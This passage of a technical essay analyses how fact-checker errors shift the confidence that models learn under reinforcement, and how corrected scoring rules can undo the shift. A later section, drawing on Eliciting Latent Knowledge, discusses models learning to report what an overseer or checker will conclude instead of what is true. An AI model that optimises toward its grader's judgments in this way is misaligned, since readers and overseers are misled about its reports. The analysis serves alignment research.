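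Longer sources also lowered the scores. Every model did best when given only the key passage and worse when it had to find that passage within a page. Going from one page to ten excerpts lowered the open models' scores by a further 0.05 to 0.11, but barely lowered those of the two commercial models. Llama-3.1-Swallow did hardly better with ten excerpts than with no evidence, where it scored 0.444. Real searches are harder, because Niwa and colleagues always included the key passage among the excerpts.

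Performance dropped most when the question and the full answer were added to the checker's input. LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of claims "supported" when it was given the key passage, and 93% when it could also see the answer, even though its instructions said that agreement with the answer was not evidence. The other open models showed a similar bias, while the commercial models' performance dropped much less. A small checker that reads the whole answer may therefore treat one confident sentence as support for the next.

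### What the labels count as true

Measuring a checker's errors requires someone to decide what is true, and JSFactCheckBench documents how its annotators decided. Each label holds for a stated date, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, for example when a company alters a product. A model trained on older text may give an answer that was correct last year and still be marked false. Giving the checkers the date significantly changed three models' scores, but did not always improve them.

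The annotators found 48.6% of the claims supported and 13.1% refuted. Another 9.1% were opinions or other unverifiable statements. The remaining 29.2% asserted a fact that the evidence did not settle, such as the exact minute someone named Ohtani was born. Only two claims in the collection lacked an approved page to read, so "not enough information" nearly always means that the annotators had pages to consult but could not decide. However, when a claim was that something had not been announced, and no page mentioned an announcement, they counted the claim as supported.

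To check the labels, two more people judged 50 of the claims again, and both matched the original verdicts on 94% of them. They were given the passage that the first annotators had used, so the figure shows that people read the same evidence alike, not that a new search would have led to the same verdict. Labelling each claim took three annotators about nine minutes in total and cost about $7.50. At that price, labelling 100,000 claims for training would cost $750,000, which is why developers rely on automated checkers despite their errors.

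### When "not enough evidence" counts as false

A reward based on true-or-false marks can't use a third label, and the simplest solution is to count every unsupported claim as false. In JSFactCheckBench, that would mark 809 claims as false, although the evidence contradicts only 250 of them.

*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checker on long medical answers in which clinicians had marked the errors. The checker, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a search over 30 million medical passages, chose between "supported", "refuted", "no evidence" and "ambiguous". When only "refuted" counted as false, it caught 26% of the sentences with errors, so e0, the share it missed, was 0.74. When every label except "supported" counted as false, it caught 56%, and e0 fell to 0.44. But false alarms more than tripled, and so did e1, the share of correct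 sentences it flagged as false. The share of its alarms that were right fell from 56% to 47%.

The choice of search tool also had a large effect. On the same answers, GPT-5.4 labelled 26% of claims "no evidence" with one tool and 8% with another. If that label counts as false, many claims get a different reward only because the tool changed.

Suppose a model is 90% sure of a claim about an obscure village, and the checker finds decisive evidence on such claims only half the time, whether they are true or false. The checker marks the claim true only if it is true and the evidence turns up, so the probability of that mark, m, is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Under the Brier score, honestly stating 90% scores −0.45 on average, while stating 45% scores about −0.25, so training would push the model's stated confidence down to 45%. For an equally likely claim about a famous city, where evidence turns up 95%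 of the time, training would push it to about 86%. The model's stated confidence would then partly reflect how well documented a subject is.

A developer could leave unsettled claims out of the reward. In the village example, this makes 90% the best report again, but only because evidence was equally likely to turn up for true and false claims. Evidence is often less likely to turn up for false claims, since few people publish a page to deny a detail that a model has just invented. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right, and evidence turns up for half of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones. Of the claims that get graded, 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.04), or 88%, are true. The model would learn to write 88% where it should write 60%, and it would receive no penalty for confident inventions that no page mentions.

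## Being true and being marked true

The argument that a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy has four premises:

1. The mark equals the truth.
2. The stated confidence does not affect the mark.
3. The model maximises its expected score.
4. Nothing else in the reward depends on the stated confidence.

If all four premises hold, q = p is the best report, but any of them can fail. A checker might pass more claims when they are marked "99% sure". Training might stop before the model reaches the highest score. A developer might add a bonus for sounding decisive. But a checker that makes mistakes is enough to move the best report away from p, even if the other three hold exactly.

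### The best report when the grader errs

Suppose the errors are class-conditional, with a false-positive rate e0 and a false-negative rate e1. A claim can be correct and pass, which has probability p(1 − e1), or it can be wrong and pass, which has probability (1 − p)e0. The chance of being marked true is the sum of the two:

m = p(1 − e1) + (1 − p)e0 = e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)p = e0 + Jp.

The Brier score now compares q with the mark z, so m replaces p in the earlier calculation. The average reward is −(q − m)² − m(1 − m), which is highest only at q = m. The same substitution works for the logarithmic score and every other strictly proper rule.

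Take a grader that passes 20% of wrong claims and fails 10% of correct ones, so that J is 0.7.

| Probability of being true, p | Best report, m | Average Brier reward lost by reporting p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.865 | 0.007 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.029 |

A claim that is certainly true has a 90% chance of passing, and one that is certainly false has a 20% chance, so the best report always lies between 20% and 90%. The grader's errors move the best report towards e0/(e0 + e1), which is 0.67 here. The best report equals the true probability only when that probability is 0.67, and otherwise it is 30% closer to 0.67 than the true probability is. In general, J determines how much closer it is, and the balance between the two kinds of error determines the point it moves towards.

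The error rates that GauntletScore and GPT-4-turbo showed on LLM-AggreFact give an idea of how large the effect could be in practice.

| Checker and type of claim | Squeezes towards | m if p = 0.95 | m if p = 0.50 | m if p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore, average of all datasets | 0.56 | 0.789 | 0.524 | 0.287 |
| GauntletScore, answers to experts' questions | 0.51 | 0.595 | 0.505 | 0.425 |
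| GPT-4-turbo, news summaries | 0.97 | 0.965 | 0.845 | 0.739 |

On experts' questions, a model would do best to state a confidence between 40% and 61% for every claim. On news summaries, GPT-4-turbo marks so many false claims as true that a model would do best to state 74% confidence in a claim that is only 10% likely to be true. These numbers assume that, within each dataset, the checker's error rate depends only on whether the claim is true. Real checkers' errors also depend on topic and wording, so the distortion for a particular claim could be larger or smaller.

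The incentive to report m is often weak under the Brier score. With the 20% and 10% error rates, a model that honestly writes 95% loses less than a hundredth of a point per claim. The logarithmic score makes the incentive much stronger near the extremes. For a claim with p = 0.99, the best report is 0.893, and writing 0.99 instead lowers the score by an average of 0.16 under the logarithmic score and 0.009 under the Brier score. A developer who chooses the logarithmic score because it punishes overconfidence severely will also get a model that follows the checker's mistakes more closely.

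### Calibrated against the marks

A model that reports m looks perfectly calibrated if the checker also supplies the test labels. Suppose the model makes 3,000 claims, 1,000 at each of the three probabilities in the first table above, and reports 86.5%, 55% and 27%. The checker passes about 865, 550 and 270 of them, so the expected calibration error (ECE) against the marks is close to zero. But 950, 500 and 100 of the claims are true, which gives an ECE of 0.10 against the truth. For a model that honestly reports 95%, 50% and 10%, the two results are reversed, so a developer who had only the marks would choose the wrong model.

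If J is positive, m rises with p, so claims that are more likely to be true still get higher numbers after the squeeze. Readers can therefore use the numbers just as well to decide which claims to check first. But a reader who checks everything below 90% would end up checking every claim, because no report exceeds 90%.

The same algebra also appears in medical imaging. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, adjusted the confidence of image classifiers by temperature scaling. This standard method divides a network's raw scores by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled images. It never changes which diagnosis the network picks. Penso replaced 20% of the labels in that set with random wrong ones, then measured calibration on correctly labelled images. Here e1 is 0.2, and e0 is 0.2 divided by the number of wrong diagnoses, because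 a wrong pick occasionally matches a wrong label. From these rates and the network's accuracy, one can predict how far confidence should fall below accuracy. The table compares that prediction with Penso's results for ResNet-50, one of three network designs.

| Images | Accuracy | Predicted gap | ECE, noisy labels | ECE, clean labels | ECE, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 65.8% | 0.127 | 0.118 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
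| Skin lesions | 91.1% | 0.179 | 0.165 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| Colon tissue | 86.0% | 0.168 | 0.129 | 0.023 | 0.115 |

In all three cases, adjusting the network's confidence to the noisy labels made calibration worse than leaving it unadjusted. Calibration worsened most for skin lesions, where the network was most accurate and already well calibrated. Penso explains that wrong labels make an accurate network look overconfident, so the method lowers its confidence. The predictions are fairly close for chest X-rays and skin lesions and too high for colon tissue. A perfect match was unlikely because a single temperature can't reproduce the squeeze exactly.

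### The reward for choosing an answer

Developers usually reward the answer and the confidence together. With correct marks, the RLCR reward has a highest average of p². With an imperfect grader it becomes z − (q − z)², and its average is

m − m(1 − m) − (q − m)² = m² − (q − m)².

The best report is again q = m, which earns m² on average. If J is positive, m² rises with p, so the answer most likely to be true still earns the most. With e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.1, the two earlier candidate answers, which have a 0.6 and a 0.3 chance of being right, have a 0.62 and a 0.41 chance of passing. They earn 0.38 and 0.17 on average, compared with 0.36 and 0.09 under a perfect grader. A deliberately wrong answer can now earn 0.04 on average if the model gives it 20% confidence, which is less than either honest attempt earns. If J were zero, every answer would earn the same amount, and if J were negative,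 the answer least likely to be true would earn the most.

False positives also change how much the model gains by improving. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 is now worth 0.11 instead of 0.17, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth 0.04 instead of 0.03. The joint reward therefore favours progress on easy questions less than it did with a perfect grader.

### How accuracy survives random errors

This fairly reassuring result about choosing answers matches the main finding of *Rate or Fate?*, which Rad and colleagues published in January 2026. They concluded that, for accuracy, grading errors affect "rate, not fate", meaning that they slow training down but don't change where it ends up.

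They studied rewards for correctness alone. A correct answer earns 1 − e1 on average and a wrong one earns e0, so the difference between them is J. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the points that false positives add to every answer, and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Let w be the probability that the model writes a wrong answer to some question. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, w changes over time according to

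dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. A grader with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one, but in this model it leads to the same place.

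To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using 10,239 problems with test suites. They randomly flipped the test suites' verdicts at chosen rates, trained for 1,410 steps (two passes through the problems), and repeated each setting five times. They measured accuracy on 594 other problems. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of these on its first attempt.

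| J | e0 | e1 | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction changed at J = 0, as predicted. With J slightly below zero, the model lost nearly all of its ability to solve the problems. With grader error rates of 20% and 10%, it improved by 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 with a perfect grader.

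At J = 0.3, false negatives did less harm than false positives. The equation can account for this because σ is small when nearly all answers get the same mark, and a small σ makes each update larger. At the starting accuracy, a grader whose only mistake is to fail 70% of correct answers should move the model more than twice as fast as one whose only mistake is to pass 70% of wrong answers. Late in training, the second grader should be faster, because the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t², where t is training time, if the grader never fails a correct answer, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does.

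Two passes are too few to show where training ends, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about that. They also switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. With the penalty on, their equation settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J leaves more wrong answers at that point. Random grading errors then lower final accuracy as well as the speed of learning.

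Other experiments support a qualified version of the claim. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning and found that random errors mostly slow learning, but lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or the drift penalty is on. In one of the studies, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test although the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the equation predicts only slower progress.

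*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the grader's false positive and false negative rates between 5% and 50% on a task graded by unit tests. The best average test score during training was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, and 0.895 with 30% false positives and 40% false negatives. The experimenters used only one random seed, and a peak score doesn't reflect any later decline. With both rates at 50%, where the marks contain no information, the peak was still 0.781, so this measure probably understates the harm from grading errors.

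Accuracy is less robust when the errors follow a pattern. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with supposedly wrong answers from a model. The experimenters checked these answers and, according to Gupta and Joshi, found that 16.4% were correct. With labels that were actually wrong, accuracy fell steadily as their share rose, and a model trained only on them lost 9 points on a mathematics test. A grader that uses a wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time, so its errors are no longer class-conditional.

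### Why longer training does not correct the confidence

Even purely random grading errors change the stated confidence at which training ends. The slope of the average Brier score with respect to q is 2(m − q), which is zero at m, so training moves q towards m and stops there. When the model reports honestly (q = p), the slope is 2(m − p), so training moves it away from honesty unless p is the one probability that the errors leave unchanged. J and e0 determine the stated confidence at which training ends, whereas in training for accuracy, J affects how fast the model changes.

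GRPO's subtraction of the group average doesn't help here. Suppose the model makes the same claim eight times with eight different confidences. The term −m(1 − m) is the same for all eight, so it cancels. But the penalty (q − m)² varies, so the copies with confidences closest to m have expected rewards above the group average.

More marks from the same checker don't help either, because they only give the model a more exact estimate of m. Suppose a model starts training by stating 100% confidence in claims that have a 95% chance of being true. Under the 20% and 10% error rates, its confidence falls towards 86.5%, passing through 95%, where it is perfectly calibrated against the truth. Further training worsens that calibration, while the ECE measured against the marks keeps improving.

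If every answer the model gave were correct, p would be 1, but the best confidence to report would still be 1 − e1, where e1 is the grader's false-negative rate. With a rate of 10%, the model would report 90% confidence in every answer.

### An experiment with flipped labels

Accuracy and confidence diverged in this way in a small experiment from November 2026. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) studied Laya, a network with about 395 million parameters that reads a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a complaint. Laya returns a probability for each option and writes no text. A language model had written the 2,818 training examples and their labels. Khan and Misri replaced roughly 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels with a different option chosen at random, trained Laya on the result, and tested it on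 1,065 examples whose labels they had not changed.

| Labels replaced | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points | 0.070 |
| 10% | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 points | 0.064 |
| 20% | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 points | 0.131 |
| 40% | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 points | 0.244 |

Replacing 10% of the labels had no detectable effect on accuracy but lowered average confidence by about 11 points. The model went from somewhat overconfident to somewhat underconfident, and the ECE hardly changed because it doesn't distinguish between the two. With 40% replaced, accuracy was about 9 points lower and average confidence almost 40 points lower.

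The fall is close to what the formula for m would suggest. If someone flipped the test labels at the same rates as the training labels, Laya's choices would match at least 79%, 67% and 48% of them in the three noisy runs. Its average confidence was 82%, 71% and 54%, which roughly tracked the chance of agreeing with a label from the corrupted source. Some of the excess may be overconfidence, which Laya also showed with clean labels.

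When Khan and Misri instead replaced 20% of the labels with the option that Laya most often confuses with the right one, accuracy fell further, to 79.4%, but confidence was only 7.2 points below accuracy. When label errors repeat the same plausible mistake, the model learns to make that mistake and gets less evidence that the labels are unreliable.

The experiment is limited evidence about language models trained by reinforcement. Each noisy setting had only one run, and Laya is a classifier that learns directly from labels, not from rewards for confidence it states. Laya's training program also adjusts confidence at the end, using a held-back portion of the same corrupted data. Wrong labels could therefore have lowered confidence during training, during that adjustment, or both, and no run separates the two effects. A language model produced all the labels, including those in the test, though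 a second model agreed with 96.5% of the test labels. Penso's experiments, which covered three kinds of image and three network designs, make it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of one run.

Penso also trained networks and adjusted their confidence on labels with the same 20% noise, using a training method designed to tolerate wrong labels. Accuracy on the skin and colon images fell by only about one point compared with clean labels. The ECE after ordinary temperature scaling was about 0.12 on both, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 when the adjustment used clean labels. A developer therefore can't conclude from stable accuracy that the model's confidence is still reliable.

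### Reporting what one knows or what an overseer will conclude

The gap between p and m is a simple case of a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes for much more capable systems. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI chooses among complicated plans by predicting what a camera will show, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI must in some sense represent the theft, since it predicts the video correctly, but the people watching see only a diamond.

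An obvious remedy is to train a part of the AI, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?". People supply the right answers in cases simple enough for them to judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" answers with what the AI has worked out about the room. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video. As long as people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. Their answers differ later, when a plan fools the camera.

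If the people labelling the training data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator and the direct translator no longer score equally. Training favours the simulator because only it copies the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this case aside because they thought that developers could plausibly reduce labelling errors to almost nothing, and that the problem was hard enough without them.

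Automated fact-checkers routinely make mistakes. A model that reports p, the probability that a claim is true, behaves like the direct translator. A model that reports m, the probability that the checker will mark the claim true, behaves like the human simulator, except that it predicts the checker's judgment instead of a person's. Under the Brier score, reporting m earns (m − p)² more per claim on average than reporting p. This difference is small, but it applies to nearly every claim.

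Class-conditional errors also look fairly harmless by comparison. If J is positive, each value of m corresponds to exactly one value of p, so a report of m still contains all the model's information about whether the claim is true, and someone who knew the error rates could calculate p from it. When a human simulator answers "yes, the diamond is there" after an undetected theft, its answer leaves out the AI's information about the theft, and no formula can recover that information from the answer.

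Christiano and colleagues consider better labels as one remedy. For example, someone could secretly tamper with the vault and then label the case truthfully, so that simulating an ordinary observer would no longer score well. They object that the reporter could learn to simulate a more careful observer instead. Better fact-checkers leave the same problem. A checker with lower error rates brings m, the chance that a claim is marked true, closer to p, the chance that it is true, but the best report is still the chance that this checker will pass the claim.

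### Whether reporting m is dishonest

Suppose the prompt asks "How likely is this claim to be correct?" and the model writes 86.5% when its information supports 95%. The answer is wrong, but it is less clear that the model has been dishonest, since dishonesty suggests that it had the right answer and gave another.

Christiano and colleagues use a strict test for a bad answer from a model that knows better. The model must understand the question, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, and it must know that the answer is wrong. A model that reports m may not meet any of these conditions. Training never gives it a reason to distinguish "correct" from "passes the checker", because both questions lead to the same reward. A single claim turns out either true or false, so it can't show that 86.5% was wrong, and the error appears only over many claims. The model may also never have calculated 95%.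 It might have learned only which sorts of claim tend to pass, in which case it is sincerely reporting its only estimate.

A model's behaviour could provide some evidence of whether it distinguishes the probability that an answer is true from the probability that it will be marked true. If the model writes 86.5% in its usual format but 95% when told that a panel of experts will judge the answer, it can evidently tell the two apart, and the case for calling the first number dishonest is much stronger. If it writes 86.5% both times, it may have lost the distinction or learned to write the rewarded number in every context.

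Reports of m can mislead readers even if they aren't false. One could argue that they are accurate, because in the trained format "confidence" has come to mean the chance of passing the checker. Anyone who knows the checker's error rates can convert that number into the chance that the claim is true. But the reader of a biography or a medical answer doesn't know those rates and has no reason to suspect that a conversion is needed. If GPT-4-turbo had graded the training claims with the error rates it showed on news summaries, a reader would see 74% beside a claim that is probably false, and would be misled whether or not the model knew that.

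Changing the prompt does not remove the incentive to report m. A developer could tell the model to ignore the checker and report only the chance that the claim is true. But if the same marks still determined the reward, reporting m would still earn the highest average score.

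## Correcting the score for known error rates

If a grader's errors are class-conditional, the best report is m = e0 + Jp. Because m is linear in p, a developer who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion. The developer can apply the correction to the number shown to the reader, the number the program scores, or the rewards for a pass and a fail.

### Three places for the correction

The simplest correction leaves training unchanged. The model learns to report m, and a program converts each reported value q to (q − e0)/J before a reader sees it. With e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.1, J is 0.7, so a report of 86.5% becomes (0.865 − 0.2)/0.7 = 95%, and 27% becomes 10%. Penso corrects the confidence of image classifiers in a similar way, using an estimated model of the label noise.

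Converting the report works only if the model has learned to write m. Partway through training, it may still write 95% for a claim that has a 95% chance of being true, and the formula turns that into 107%. A report of 10% becomes −14%. The program can cut these values off at 0% and 100%, but a value outside that range means the model is not yet reporting m, so its other reports may convert to wrong values too.

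A second repair applies the same line inside the reward. The model writes q, and the program squeezes it to e0 + Jq, the chance of passing that q implies, and scores that number against the mark. Under the Brier score the reward is −(e0 + Jq − z)², and its average is

−J²(q − p)² − m(1 − m).

This is highest at q = p, so the model learns to write the number that the reader wants.

Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, leave the report as it is and change the payments. Let S(q, 1) be the ordinary score for confidence q when the claim is true, and S(q, 0) the score when it is false. A surrogate scoring rule pays

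- [(1 − e0)·S(q, 1) − e1·S(q, 0)]/J if the grader passes the claim,
- [(1 − e1)·S(q, 0) − e0·S(q, 1)]/J if the grader fails it.

The table shows average rewards for a claim with a 95% chance of being true, using the Brier score and the same error rates.

| Stated confidence | No correction | Squeezed report | Surrogate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86.5% | −0.117 | −0.120 | −0.055 |
| 95% | −0.124 | −0.117 | −0.048 |
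| 100% | −0.135 | −0.118 | −0.050 |

Both corrected rewards are highest at a stated confidence of 95%, but only the surrogate score also matches the average from a perfect grader, −0.95 × 0.05 = −0.0475.

### Why the surrogate score equals the true score on average

Suppose the claim is true. The grader passes it with probability 1 − e1 and fails it with probability e1, so the average payment is

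{(1 − e1)[(1 − e0)·S(q, 1) − e1·S(q, 0)] + e1[(1 − e1)·S(q, 0) − e0·S(q, 1)]}/J.

The two terms with S(q, 0) cancel. The coefficient of S(q, 1) is (1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e0e1, which equals 1 − e0 − e1, or J. Dividing by J leaves S(q, 1). If the claim is false, the same steps leave S(q, 0). The average for each claim therefore equals the score an error-free grader would give, whatever the model's confidence and however likely the claim is to be true.

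If a model states 90% confidence in a claim, its Brier score is −0.01 if the claim is true and −0.81 if it is false. Suppose the grader passes 20% of false claims and fails 10% of true ones. The corrected score is then (0.8 × −0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81)/0.7 = 0.104 for a pass and (0.9 × −0.81 + 0.2 × 0.01)/0.7 = −1.039 for a fail. On average, the corrected score equals the Brier score. A true claim passes 90% of the time, so it averages 0.9 × 0.104 − 0.1 × 1.039 = −0.01. A false claim passes 20% of the time, so it averages 0.2 × 0.104 − 0.8 × 1.039 = −0.81.

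The formula comes from research on classifiers trained on unreliable labels. Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 that knowing the two error rates lets you turn a loss on noisy labels into an unbiased estimate of the loss on clean ones. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) applied the idea to paying forecasters. Meteorologists have the same problem, because records of events such as tornadoes contain mistakes. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) proposed "error-corrected" scores that also match the true score on average.

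Under the Brier score, squeezing the report and using the surrogate score push the stated confidence, q, in the same direction for a given claim, and only the strength of the push differs. Both rewards depend on the squared distance between q and a corrected mark, (z − e0)/J. In this example, the corrected mark is 1.14 for a pass and −0.29 for a fail. It averages 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones. The reward for a squeezed report is −J² times the squared distance. The surrogate score is minus the squared distance, plus a term that does not contain q.

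The two corrections differ more when the model also chooses its answer. The surrogate formula works for any reward that depends on the truth, including RLCR's point for correctness plus the Brier score. The corrected reward again averages p² − (q − p)², and a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing, whether or not the grader passes it. With a squeezed report and one point for a pass, an honest report averages m², the same as without any correction, so the reward gives the model the same incentives to improve as the faulty grader's uncorrected scores.

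For the logarithmic score, squeezing is a better choice than the surrogate. At 99.9% confidence, the surrogate logarithmic score gives a reward of 0.99 for a pass and −8.9 for a fail, and both rewards grow in size without limit as confidence approaches 100%. A squeezed report always lies between 20% and 90% here, so the reward never falls below ln 0.1, or −2.3.

### What a weak grader costs

The surrogate payment for a pass minus the one for a fail is [S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)]/J. This gap is 1/J times as large as under a perfect grader, while the average payment stays the same. Liu and Chen prove that the variance has J² in its denominator. The next table applies the formulas to the invented grader above and to the error rates of GauntletScore, the commercial checker tested on LLM-AggreFact. The last two columns give the number of marks a developer needs to estimate the average score as precisely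 as one mark from a perfect grader would.

| Grader | J | Pass at q = 0.9 | Fail at q = 0.9 | Marks needed, p = 0.5 | Marks needed, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates of 20% and 10% | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.04 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| GauntletScore, all datasets | 0.59 | 0.24 | −1.12 | 2.9 | 10 |
| GauntletScore, experts' questions | 0.20 | 1.57 | −2.43 | 25 | 127 |

A tenfold loss may be acceptable for a developer with a million marks on ordinary claims. On experts' questions, the correction is close to useless for claims that the model knows well, because the grader marks 39.5% of true claims as wrong, and these mistakes far outnumber the model's real errors. Squeezing the report doesn't avoid this problem. The scores vary less, but the incentive to be honest also shrinks, in proportion to J². With J at 0.2, a model whose confidence is off by 20 points loses an average of only 0.0016 per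 claim.

### Normalising rewards within a group

A correct average is useful only if the training method preserves it. In GRPO, subtracting the group's average reward is harmless. In *AlphaBet*, a method for training models to forecast events, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that this subtraction only multiplies the average update from a proper score by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of responses in the group. The update keeps its direction and, with eight responses, shrinks by an eighth.

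GRPO next divides by the group's standard deviation, which can destroy the guarantee even with a perfect grader. Suppose every response in a group makes the same claim, with confidences bunched around 70%, and the claim has a 70% chance of being true. One more point of confidence changes the Brier score 2.33 times as much if the claim is false as if it is true, so the rewards are also 2.33 times as spread out when it is false. This difference kept the model honest, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it. The model is then rewarded as if the odds of the claim being true were roughly 5.4 to 1 instead of 7 to 3, so it gains by moving towards 84%. At 84% the difference removed by the division is larger, so the model's confidence keeps rising.

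Bereket and Leskovec observed this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025). They first used the logarithmic score to train a very simple model to predict random yes-or-no outcomes in 20 categories. With standard GRPO, the model learned to give the lowest available probability, 1%, to every category whose true probability was below 50%, and the highest, 99%, to every category above it. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments.

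| Task | ECE, standard GRPO | ECE, no division | Accuracy, standard GRPO | Accuracy, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random outcomes | 0.239 | 0.002 | 75% | 75% |
| Gene-editing experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 | 67% | 68% |

Accuracy hardly changed in either task. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with a much larger model on questions with more than two possible outcomes. They add that on such questions the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

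With a faulty grader and a surrogate score, the same algebra applies, but the direction in which dividing by the standard deviation pushes confidence depends on whether m, the chance of a pass, is above one half. If the grader passes 20% of false claims and fails 10% of true ones, a claim with a 45% chance of being true has a 51.5% chance of passing. Dividing by the standard deviation would push confidence in that claim towards 100%, even though the developer had corrected the score. This calculation assumes that the whole group shares one mark. If each response makes a different claim and gets its own mark, one mark affects the spread much less, so the distortion should be smaller in large groups.

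When rewards depend only on correctness, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the correction entirely. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) replaces each mark with the corrected mark (z − e0)/J. This shifts and stretches all the rewards in a group equally, and standardising them reverses both changes. The paper therefore either omits the division or divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect grader would have produced. With marks flipped at rates of 20% and 10%, Qwen3-0.6B scored 75.7% on a set of school mathematics problems without correction, 75.4% with the corrected marks alone, and 77.9% with the adjusted division as well. With clean marks, it scored 78.4%.

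El Mansouri and colleagues also tested the correction with reward models, networks that grade answers and make mistakes. When they left out the division, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose by between 2.3 and 6.7 points. In this setting, subtracting the group average removes e0, so the corrected reward is the ordinary one divided by J. The gain must therefore come from updates that are larger relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model. A reward for stated confidence doesn't simplify like this, because the correction also changes which report earns the most. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well surrogate scores train confidence.

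### Estimating the rates from gold labels

To estimate e0 and e1, a developer needs gold labels, which are verdicts from a source much more reliable than the grader, such as a panel of experts. The grader's two error rates on the claims with gold labels are the estimates.

The same two rates correct a model's overall score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

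true rate = (pass rate − e0)/J.

If a grader with e0 = 0.4 and e1 = 0.1 passes 75 of 100 claims, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of (0.75 − 0.4)/0.5 = 70%. This is the same conversion used for a single report, applied to an average. A developer can also apply it to each bin of a calibration test to estimate the ECE against the truth from the grader's marks alone.

Suppose experts have labelled 200 correct and 200 wrong claims, and the true error rates are 20% and 10%. The standard error of the first estimate is √(0.2 × 0.8/200) = 0.028, and that of the second is √(0.1 × 0.9/200) = 0.021, so J has a standard error of 0.035. If the estimate of e0 is too high by a small amount d, the converted report is too low by about (1 − p)d/J. If the estimate of e1 is too high by d, the report is too high by about pd/J. Together they give a standard error of

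√[(1 − p)²·e0(1 − e0)/200 + p²·e1(1 − e1)/200]/J.

| Grader | p = 0.10 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates of 20% and 10% | 3.6 points | 2.5 points | 2.9 points |
| GauntletScore, all datasets | 4.5 points | 3.4 points | 4.4 points |
| GauntletScore, experts' questions | 15.7 points | 12.2 points | 16.4 points |

These errors don't average out over a training run, because every reward uses the same two estimates. For the weakest grader, when a claim is very likely or very unlikely to be true, a 95% interval would extend about 30 points on either side of the true probability. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many gold labels.

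The formula also shows how to divide the experts' labels between correct and wrong claims. If most of a model's claims are probably true, e1 affects the corrected score more, so the experts should label more correct claims than wrong ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and then using the first estimates to divide the rest.

When J is near zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula can fail completely. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models grade two other models' answers to mathematics and biology exam questions.

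| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

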